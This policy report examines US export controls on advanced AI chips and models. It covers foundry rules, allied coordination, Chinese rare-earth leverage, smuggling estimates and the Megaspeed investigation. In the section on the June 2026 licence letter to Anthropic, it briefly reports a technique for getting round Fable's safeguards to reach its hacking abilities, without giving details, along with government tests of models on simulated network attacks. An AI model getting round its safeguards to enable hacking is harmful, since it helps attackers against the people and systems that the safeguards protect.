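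In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS maintained that the requirement had applied all along, and that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule covered only what that rule had added. This reading is reasonable but came late. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether they had left a loophole. Tech Times puts the gap at nearly 18 months, although May 2025 to May 2026 is little more than 12.

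BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had. That was probably unavoidable, since switching off working data centres would have hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. But it let companies that had bought chips during the confusion keep running them, at least until BIS gave further notice.

### Making factories check their customers

A foundry may make an AI chip for a forbidden buyer without realising it. BIS (2025) explained why in its January foundry due-diligence rule. Foundries had been told to look more closely at chips with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but BIS found that smaller chips could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die that looked modest and have another company package it into a more powerful chip. Contracts sometimes stopped the foundry from examining the design file, and even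 with the file, an engineer may find it hard to work out how fast the finished chip will be.

The rule reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a logic chip with an advanced process, it must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres unless someone trustworthy shows otherwise. The original rule offered three ways to do that:

| Who vouches for the chip | Condition |
|---|---|
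| The designer | BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets set criteria, and it states that the chip is below the performance limits |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself outside China and the other embargoed countries, and confirms facts about the finished product |
| An outside packaging company | BIS has approved the company, and it confirms the same kind of facts |

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a foundry must confirm whether the finished package contains HBM and how many transistors it has. The main limit is 30 billion transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. Because the limit applies to the whole package, a designer cannot avoid it by splitting a large processor into several small pieces. Transistor count is a poor measure of speed, but a foundry and a packager can check it without taking the customer's word.

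A chip designer based in Taiwan or one of a group of friendly countries can count as "authorised" without individual approval if it has no parent in an embargoed country and supplies information about its customers, which the foundry passes to BIS. Such designers would have had to apply for full approval in April 2026, but BIS (2026) moved the deadline to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer that applies will get only 180 more days of authorised status while BIS decides.

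The May 2025 announcement made foundries unsure about this rule as well. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to BIS asking it to confirm that the rule still applied. He warned that TSMC might think it could send unpackaged chips to unapproved designers outside China without checks. He said such exports had helped Huawei obtain millions of chips.

The November 2026 rule kept the presumption and made it harder to overcome for designers who are neither approved nor authorised, if they or their parent companies are in places where advanced AI chips require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed some of the ways a foundry or packager could vouch for these designers' chips. The designers now have a stronger reason to seek approval, which means telling the American government about their business.

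This can hurt companies that have broken no rule. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, 이 (2026) reports that BIS has sharply cut back the fast route through approved packagers to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries. The route also helped Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies serve foreign designers quickly, and these companies may now lose orders.

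### A chip designed in Singapore

An invented example shows how these rules combine. A Singaporean company designs an AI chip with a TPP of 8,000. TSMC makes it in Taiwan and packages it with Korean memory. A Thai company buys 2,000 of the chips for a data centre near Bangkok, and none of them ever enter the United States.

| Event | Where American law attaches |
|---|---|
| Engineers in Singapore use American design software | The software and the keys that renew it are subject to export rules |
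| TSMC makes the chip with American tools | The foreign direct product rule applies |
| TSMC prepares to ship the chip | TSMC must presume that it is a restricted AI chip, and in this case the presumption is correct |
| The servers go to Thailand | Thailand is one of the five countries that have needed a licence since November 2026 |
| A Chinese company turns out to own the Thai buyer | The ultimate-parent test requires a licence, and would do so in any country |
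| The data centre later rents its chips to a Chinese company | The owner or operator needs a licence above 12 million TPP, which is 1,500 of these chips |

If the data centre were in Norway and had a Norwegian owner and local customers, the last three requirements would not apply. The owner would still need a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese company later, because American rules continue to apply to the chips after each sale.

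The American government can't easily find out how chips are used abroad. TSMC can count the transistors and check the designer, but it can't know what the Thai company will do with the servers in 2028. The Thai company knows, but reporting misuse could lose it a large customer. If the company broke the rules, Washington could add it to the Entity List and stop further supplies.

### A licence for a running model

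In June 2026 the US government used the law behind these chip rules, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to restrict access to finished AI models. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States and even those who worked for Anthropic.

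The US government's directive reached Anthropic by letter at 5:21 pm, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They add that France's president warned European governments against relying on AI that another country could turn off without notice.

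The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the government acted because military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. The trigger was reportedly a technique for getting round Fable's safeguards and using its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk.

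The restriction lasted less than three weeks. A second letter, on June 26, allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. It had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious use, and to work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

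The legal basis was weak. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that certain exports need a licence. Just Security notes that the government has long used such letters, but never one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods at risk of reaching military intelligence users in particular countries, which is an odd basis for a rule that also applied to civilians in Canada.

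It is also doubtful whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. American rules treat giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States as an export, but they exclude software in the form that a computer runs, even though an expert could sometimes recover the original code from it. The government's best reply is that a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, a practice called distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the same rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release.

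No court decided the question. An American legal-technology company with staff in Canada sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. In November BIS used a safer legal theory, restricting cloud rental through the hardware licence.

In practice, the statute reaches further than anyone has established in court, because a company that depends on government goodwill will usually comply before disputing a demand. Anthropic complied within hours. Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications. He added that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release.

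The letter took effect faster than any chip control, but it did little to control the pace of development. It restricted who could use two finished models. Anthropic could still train the next one, though for two weeks its foreign staff had no access to the most capable models. The letter also could not have worked on a model whose weights are public.

### Chokepoints and the reasons to build around them

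Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks for money and information run through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Their main examples were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system between banks. Having an important company on its territory does not give a state this power unless its laws and institutions let it use the hub.

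The chip rules let American officials use a chokepoint, by refusing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese chipmakers, and monitor the trade, by requiring foundries to report on their customers. Licensing gives officials information even when they approve every application, because applicants have to say who will use the chips. A government hoping to turn chip controls into an agreement might care more about this information than about refusing sales.

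This power is limited because using it gives others a reason to escape it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made its GPS signal less accurate for civilians, and even after it stopped in 2000, it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe did so despite its alliance with the United States, because no promise of continued access could be fully reliable.

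Replacing foreign technology takes time, though. Europe's Galileo navigation system began offering services in 2016, and China completed its global system in 2020. An EUV machine may be harder to copy than a navigation satellite because it depends on thousands of specialised suppliers and decades of experience. American controls are only part of the reason China wants its own chip industry. BIS itself says Chinese leaders have pursued one for decades. The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy inferior domestic chips, which helps domestic suppliers improve. This does not establish how much China's chip output has risen as a result.

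Washington can cut off access to models faster than access to chips, but customers can also find substitutes for models sooner. On July 16, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic restored access to Fable, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. British and American government evaluators tested it on a simulated attack on a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. Many customers may still find it safer to use a weaker model that nobody can switch off.

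### China's rare-earth controls

China also has a chokepoint, because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, electric motors and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Within about two months, some carmakers and their suppliers had stopped production lines because they lacked magnets. Meanwhile, the United States had told chip-design software companies that they needed licences to supply China. It withdrew that requirement in July as part of a deal to resume rare earth shipments.

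On October 9, 2025, China announced much broader controls that resembled the American ones. Some products made abroad would have needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%. Others would have needed one if they were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. Officials would have reviewed case by case any exports for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. China could then have demanded to know who was buying ASML's machines and what for.

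After Presidents Trump and Xi met on October 30, China suspended the October rules until November 10, 2026, and the United States suspended its extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries until November 9, 2026. Each government could extend its own suspension. China kept its April licence requirement but agreed to make licences easier to get.

This exchange weakens the argument that the United States can tighten chip controls whenever it likes. The United States gave up a measure meant to stop listed companies from using subsidiaries to avoid controls, in return for metals its factories needed. China's hold on rare earths may fade sooner than ASML's position, because other countries have deposits and have refined the metals before, usually at higher cost. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine,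 and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and a car factory can run out of magnets in weeks.

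## Bringing other supplier and host states in

American chip controls depend on foreign governments. When American companies refuse to sell to a Chinese buyer, the buyer can turn to foreign companies that make the same product. If there are none, the buyer can try to obtain or use the American product in a third country. Supplier states such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can refuse to sell. Host states such as Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf monarchies can check who is using the chips in their data centres.

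Which states Washington needs most depends on the product. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a paper from a Washington think tank, cites figures showing that chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon provided 96% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. No foreign company could have replaced them, so for finished chips the main worry is third countries. In chipmaking equipment, by contrast, the United States accounts for 41% of the value added, and Europe and Japan for 24% each. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes directly with American firms in machines that deposit and etch layers of material on silicon. If Washington alone banned sales of such machines to China, Tokyo Electron would gain customers and Chinese factories would lose little.

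### What the supplier states control themselves

| State | Main controls under its own law | Difference from Washington | Cost to its companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Licences for EUV machines, for the better deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines since 2023, and for more measuring tools since 2025 | Allows more sales and servicing of older DUV machines | ASML made about 36% of its 2024 sales in China |
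| Japan | Licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023 | Has no counterpart to the foreign direct product rule | Tokyo Electron made over 40% of its sales in China in the year to March 2024 |
| South Korea | Licences for goods on internationally agreed lists | Had no HBM ban of its own when the American one took effect | Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China |
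| Taiwan | Licences for listed goods, and since June 2025 for supplies to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC | Relies more on naming companies than on chip speed | TSMC lost Huawei, once its second-largest customer |

The Dutch and Japanese equipment rules do not name China, which makes it a little easier for both governments to deny taking sides. Japan still hesitated. Park (2026) recalls in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that some Japanese policymakers and business leaders feared provoking Beijing and hurting companies with many Chinese customers.

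The United States rewarded Japan and the Netherlands for adopting their own controls on chipmaking equipment. When it extended its controls to more foreign-made machines in December 2024, it exempted exports from those two countries but not from South Korea or Taiwan. A government that adopts comparable controls can therefore keep making its own licensing decisions.

South Korea is in a weaker position because its companies need American tools for their factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix had standing permission to import those tools until the end of 2025, when Washington replaced it with one-year licences. If the Korean government wanted to resist the HBM rules, it would have to consider that Washington might not renew those licences.

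### The Dutch dispute over the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to adopt controls similar to its own, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). It would restrict sales of immersion DUV machines to China and support for those already there. DUV is an older technology than EUV and prints coarser circuits, but chipmakers can print finer ones by exposing the same layer several times. Ending support might take effect faster than ending sales, because the machines need regular maintenance.

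By late June, Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice to discuss the MATCH Act (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He also thought the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

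The Dutch have an obvious commercial interest in making this argument, but it is reasonable. ASML spends part of what it earns in China on research, and a ban would send some of that money to its Chinese competitors. The American request is also awkwardly timed, because Washington has been considering licences for H200 exports to China since January 2026. It is asking a Dutch company to give up Chinese customers while an American one tries to win some back. A supporter of the bill could reply that a lithography machine makes chips for many years, whereas a shipment of H200s adds a fixed amount of computing power. That is a good reason to be stricter about machines, but it does not explain why ASML should bear the cost.

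Park argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset these uneven costs if it wants allied cooperation to last. Offsetting them would be expensive. ASML's sales in China were about €10 billion in 2024, and although the bill would not affect all of them, even the lost profit could be large. A cheaper concession would be to let allies help decide what to restrict and to hold American companies to the same list.

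### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Western governments used to coordinate their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris in 1950. Its members agreed on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item usually needed the consent of all the others. CoCom closed in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it two years later, also has agreed lists, but each government decides alone whether to license a sale.

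| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at its end, all American allies | 42, including Russia |
| Target | Soviet bloc and China | No named country |
| Adding an item to the list | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
| Selling a listed item | Other members can veto all but minor exceptions | The exporting government decides |

If the Netherlands wanted to allow the sale of a listed machine to a Chinese factory, the United States could not veto it under the Wassenaar Arrangement, as it could have under CoCom. At most, it would be notified afterwards, and only if the item was sensitive and another member had recently refused a similar sale. Washington therefore has to persuade the Dutch government privately, as it did in 2019 over the first EUV machine that a Chinese company ordered from ASML, which has never delivered one to China.

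CoCom required unanimity, so its strictest member could block an export and its most permissive member could keep an item off the control list. Wassenaar kept only the veto over what goes on the list. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has been able to use that veto to obstruct new controls. In 2024 several members, including the United States, Japan, Britain and the Netherlands, responded by introducing similar controls on quantum computers and some chip technology through their own laws. The United States dropped its licence requirement for countries that had adopted similar controls.

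CoCom's veto probably mattered less than its members' agreement about the threat. They relied on American military protection, and in the early years many received American aid, which a 1951 law allowed Washington to cut off if they sold forbidden goods. The committee was less effective when members disagreed. Britain dropped the stricter controls on China in 1957, and other members followed. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the contracts, and President Reagan lifted the sanctions after five months. The MATCH Act raises a similar dispute over whose law governs European machines.

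CoCom's enforcement was weak even when governments agreed, because each member policed its own companies. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly supplied equipment that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. After the sale came to light, Congress restricted Toshiba's business in the United States and Japan tightened its export law. The American Action Forum concludes that CoCom delayed its adversaries' technological progress but did not stop them from obtaining the technology.

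Like CoCom, a compute coalition could be small and still include most of the important suppliers, but its members would find it harder to agree on a common purpose. Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese companies earn far more in China than Western companies ever earned in the Soviet Union. If the purpose were to slow AI development everywhere, members would also need a way to object to American purchases, which CoCom's members never had.

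### What Washington offers and threatens

A July 2025 executive order set up the American AI Exports Program to supply foreign buyers with American AI systems. In March 2026, the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose packages of chips, storage, models, security and applications. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese analysis, describes two kinds of group. A "pre-set" group offers the whole package at any time, while an "on-demand" group forms for one deal and supplies only what that deal requires. A foreign government gets a system that Washington has already approved, which could reduce its uncertainty about licences, but it also becomes more dependent on American companies for updates and replacements.

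In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group whose members promise to cooperate on supplies ranging from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its opening declaration, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar and India joined early in 2026. The declaration is not binding and gives no member a veto over another's exports. Eleven months after signing, Singapore was on the American list of countries with a high risk of diversion, which may lead other members to doubt the value of joining.

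The Gulf states have received more in return for specific promises. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to one company in Saudi Arabia and one in the UAE. If each chip is as fast as a B200, that equals about 80,000 H100s. Fudan University reports that the UAE accepted security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. That is more than twice the UAE's annual economic output, so it is better read as a sign of willingness than as a budget. The security conditions are more useful for designing controls, because inspectors can check whether the Huawei equipment has been removed.

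American officials considered extending this model to the whole world. According to press reports summarised by Fudan University, a BIS draft that leaked in March 2026 would have sorted purchases by size:

| Purchase | Reported requirement |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips | Exemption from individual licensing, probably with conditions |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | Government approval before applying for a licence |
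| More than 200,000 for one company | Security promises from the host government and matching investment in American AI |

Former Biden official Saif Khan said the draft could help prevent diversion but was too broad, and raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies. The administration withdrew the draft within days. A matching-investment condition does not stop a data centre from renting to the wrong customer. It also favours countries with large investment funds, so Abu Dhabi could meet it far more easily than Jakarta.

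The November 2026 rule relies on threats. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export system. People and companies involved could be put on the Entity List or temporarily lose access to American goods. The rule's summary does not define "tolerate", so Washington could accuse Malaysia, for example, of tolerating evasion whether it refused to investigate a suspicious company or investigated and found too little evidence to prosecute.

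None of these offers or threats requires a country to limit how much AI it develops. The Gulf deals and the export programme are meant to put more chips in more places. This makes American chips more widely used, but it would also give inspectors under any future agreement more sites to visit.

### How the five listed countries responded

*S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's position that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use Singapore to get around them. It will also help American officials carry out checks, as it did in June 2025 when they inspected Megaspeed, the cloud company under American investigation. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported sales in 2025 but only 1% of the chips' use, because most shipments went straight to other countries. The government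 therefore has little control over most of the chips sold there on paper, though it has good control over data centres in Singapore.

Malaysia has more to lose, because data centres made up 43.9% of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021 (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned centres had stopped before BIS announced the rule, in anticipation of new restrictions.

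Malaysian law also leaves officials poorly informed. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export American AI chips, but they need no licence to import them, and data centres do not have to disclose their customers. Officials can check the chips that exporters declare, but they have no record that would show whether others are missing. Nvidia fills part of this gap through its contracts, which require partners to provide some customer information and limit Chinese business to 49%.

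Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for the importers' names on December 1. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), he told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". Malaysia had already told its 117 approved data-centre projects not to deal with Megaspeed and six related companies that Washington blacklisted in November. The request seems easy to meet. Licence applications and the reports on American-owned sites will give BIS many of the names, and it could share them under a confidentiality agreement. Malaysia could also start requiring import licences.

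On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted that American companies might have to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but rejected any condition that would stop Chinese or other companies from investing there and producing for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He was talking about chip production, whereas the November rule mainly concerns chips entering Malaysia for data centres. Still, he made clear that Malaysia would enforce limits on American products without turning away Chinese business in general.

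Thailand and Indonesia said less. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a Thai vice minister who said her country was "prepared" and would examine data centres more closely, because it did not want to be a transit hub for chips going to China. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and consulting its industry. It had already raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested.

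Brazil was already in a trade dispute with Washington. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the licence requirement could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and private data centres it encourages through its Redata programme. Brazil said it was assessing the effects. That month it also took a complaint to the World Trade Organization, about American tariffs rather than chips. *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil* (Galão, 2026) reports that analysts saw the listing as possibly the first of several restrictions. A country already in a tariff dispute will find it hard to believe that a new control is only about security.

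### Coordination or compliance under pressure?

The Netherlands and Japan can reasonably claim to coordinate with Washington. They acted under pressure, but they wrote their own rules and decide on their own licences, and the Dutch government is now openly refusing to go further. The five listed countries had no comparable role, and Singapore's ministers were still asking American officials how the rule would work after it was announced. The host states are complying with a decision made elsewhere, although some have their own reasons to cooperate. Singapore wants to protect its reputation, and Thailand does not want to become known for smuggling.

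BIS defends the rule by arguing that rented computing power could help China develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. Long consultation would also have given Chinese customers time to sign contracts and bring in chips. But the United States has few inspectors abroad and needs local police and customs officers to do much of the enforcement. Singapore's authorities said in November that they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during their own 2025 investigation. A government that learns of new rules from an announcement and gets little help with its cases may do only what it is required to do.

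Analysts at Fudan University see the offers and the controls as parts of one system, in which the United States designs the chips, sets the rules and collects the profits. They argue that American inspections could turn data centres in Europe or South-East Asia into something like American "enclaves", and suggest that selling China limited numbers of weaker chips may be meant to keep it in a "long-term follower position". Some of this goes beyond the evidence, because they are guessing at conditions in a draft that never took effect. But the November rule does give the United States a say over the customers of data centres it does not own, and Malaysian or Brazilian officials are most likely to share this part of the criticism.

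The coalition looks weakest on chipmaking equipment, because the Netherlands supplies equipment that the United States cannot replace and is therefore freer to object. None of the five host states has refused to comply, probably because they have nowhere else to buy comparable chips in large numbers. Huawei still accounts for a small share of the world's AI computing capacity, but if it begins to export large numbers of good chips, Malaysia could accept American conditions on data centers that use Nvidia chips while letting Chinese companies fill others with Huawei chips.

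## Detecting and punishing evasion

An export licence is useful only if somebody notices diversion, American officials' term for the movement of legally exported chips to a buyer or use that the licence doesn't cover. The evidence suggests that smugglers have diverted several hundred thousand chips to China, and that investigators learned about most of the known cases long after the chips had gone.

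### How many chips reached China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. Selling restricted chips is not a crime in China, so dealers there advertise openly. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, with server sellers offering about 1,200 chips per listing and single-card sellers about 400. Together, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Because sellers may exaggerate, CNAS also drew on press investigations, and it estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000.

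The calculation multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reuses much of it, with ranges of 38 to 150 dealers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer. Seventy-five dealers selling 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, would sell 120,000 chips a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per dealer, where the top of the range is about 60 times the bottom.

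Epoch AI also estimates smuggling from cases in which prosecutors or journalists say chips left the legal trade. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its middle guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that 25% of diversion is detected. The estimate depends heavily on this guess. If 150,000 of the alleged H100 equivalents really reached China, a detection rate of 10% would imply a total of 1.5 million, while a rate of 80% would imply fewer than 190,000.

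An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk produced a third estimate by projecting the think tank's 2024 figure forward.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The last two estimates differ more over which chips were smuggled than over how many. Epoch AI assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, which do more than twice the work of an H100. The three figures are compatible, but this only weakly confirms them, because the second builds on the first and the third borrows its ranges for dealers.

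The 660,000 figure should be treated as rough for other reasons too. Two cases, Megaspeed and a group of men linked to the server maker Supermicro, account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion, and no court has ruled on either. Epoch AI also averaged two estimates, which made the published interval narrower than the interval for either one. Averaging reduces uncertainty when two methods make unrelated mistakes, but several of the same cases appear in both estimates, so their mistakes may be related.

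If the middle estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They would not have worked as a single cluster, because dealers sold many of them in lots of a few hundred. The estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, a practice that was generally legal until the remote-access rule of November 2026.

### Who answers for a resold chip

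Nvidia sells some chips directly to data-centre owners and many more through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. The server makers sell to customers or to a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. In the large alleged smuggling schemes, a company outside China bought servers as if for its own use and then passed them on.

American law is lenient towards the first seller in such a chain. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips. They must ask questions if they see warning signs, such as an order too large for the customer's business. The reseller is also liable, but the US government may need a foreign government's help to see the reseller's records or arrest anyone.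 (Grunewald also co-wrote the think tank's smuggling estimate.)

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became one of Nvidia's larger customers within two years. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites covered about 86,000, which left some 50,000 unaccounted for. This gap doesn't prove smuggling, because the chips could have been in storage or in transit, or the two counts could have used different methods.

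American investigators have given a timeline but no findings. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said jointly on November 17 that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, and no charges against Megaspeed had become public by late November 2026.

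On November 23, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, with a presumption that licence applications will be denied. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the filing cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. This is a lower standard than proof that they diverted anything.

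The companies deny wrongdoing. Megaspeed says it follows export law and cooperated with American inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Alibaba, which press reports identify as the owner of one of the other six, says that company never diverted restricted chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not name a parent company. Singapore police questioned Megaspeed's former chief executive and found no basis for prosecution, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The police are still examining whether the company broke local law.

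American lawmakers have mostly criticized the 17-month delay between the inspection and the listing. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Republican senator Pete Ricketts as saying that the State, Treasury and War departments had supported the listing and that Commerce still had to explain why it took so long. Democratic senator Maria Cantwell has also challenged Commerce's handling of the case, according to *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (EconoTimes, 2026). Megaspeed had known about the investigation since June 2025 at the latest, so the need to keep a suspect unaware would not explain the delay after that date.

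Whatever the criminal inquiry finds, the case shows a problem with relying on sellers to know their customers. A seller earns money on every chip it ships and loses money if its questions drive a customer away. Nvidia stopped selling only after investigators requested its records. But the government had been suspicious since 2024, and the official timeline does not show that it warned Nvidia before that request. Nvidia knew what it had sold and Commerce knew why the buyer looked suspicious, so a system for sharing that information might have stopped sales sooner than stricter duties on either would have.

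### What prosecutors have charged

The Department of Justice counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. In the largest case, prosecutors allege that three men linked to Supermicro, including an executive, sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that was passing them to China. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025. Supermicro is not a defendant.

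In a smaller case, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. The scheme exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. The plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China. Not all defendants are American; Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

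### Checks that could be ready within a year

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten checks that the US government could introduce in about a year, using existing law and technology. Their ratings are judgements about how well each would work against state-backed buyers, commercial buyers using shell companies, and professional smugglers. The table covers eight of the ten checks.

| Check | What it can detect | How it fails | Burden | Rating |
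|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Direct sales to a forbidden buyer | Forged papers; hidden resale | Light; software can do much of it | Low |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Orders that make no sense for the buyer | A front company with a plausible business | Light | Low |
| Ownership screening | Links to listed companies, before the sale | Missing or old company records | Light | Medium |
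| Audits of that screening | Sellers who skip their checks | Sellers who do not report a customer | Light | Medium |
| Live video of a data centre | Missing servers | Staged or AI-generated pictures | Moderate | Medium |
| On-site inspection | Missing or fake servers | Dummy equipment; poor inventory records | Heavy; few inspectors | High |
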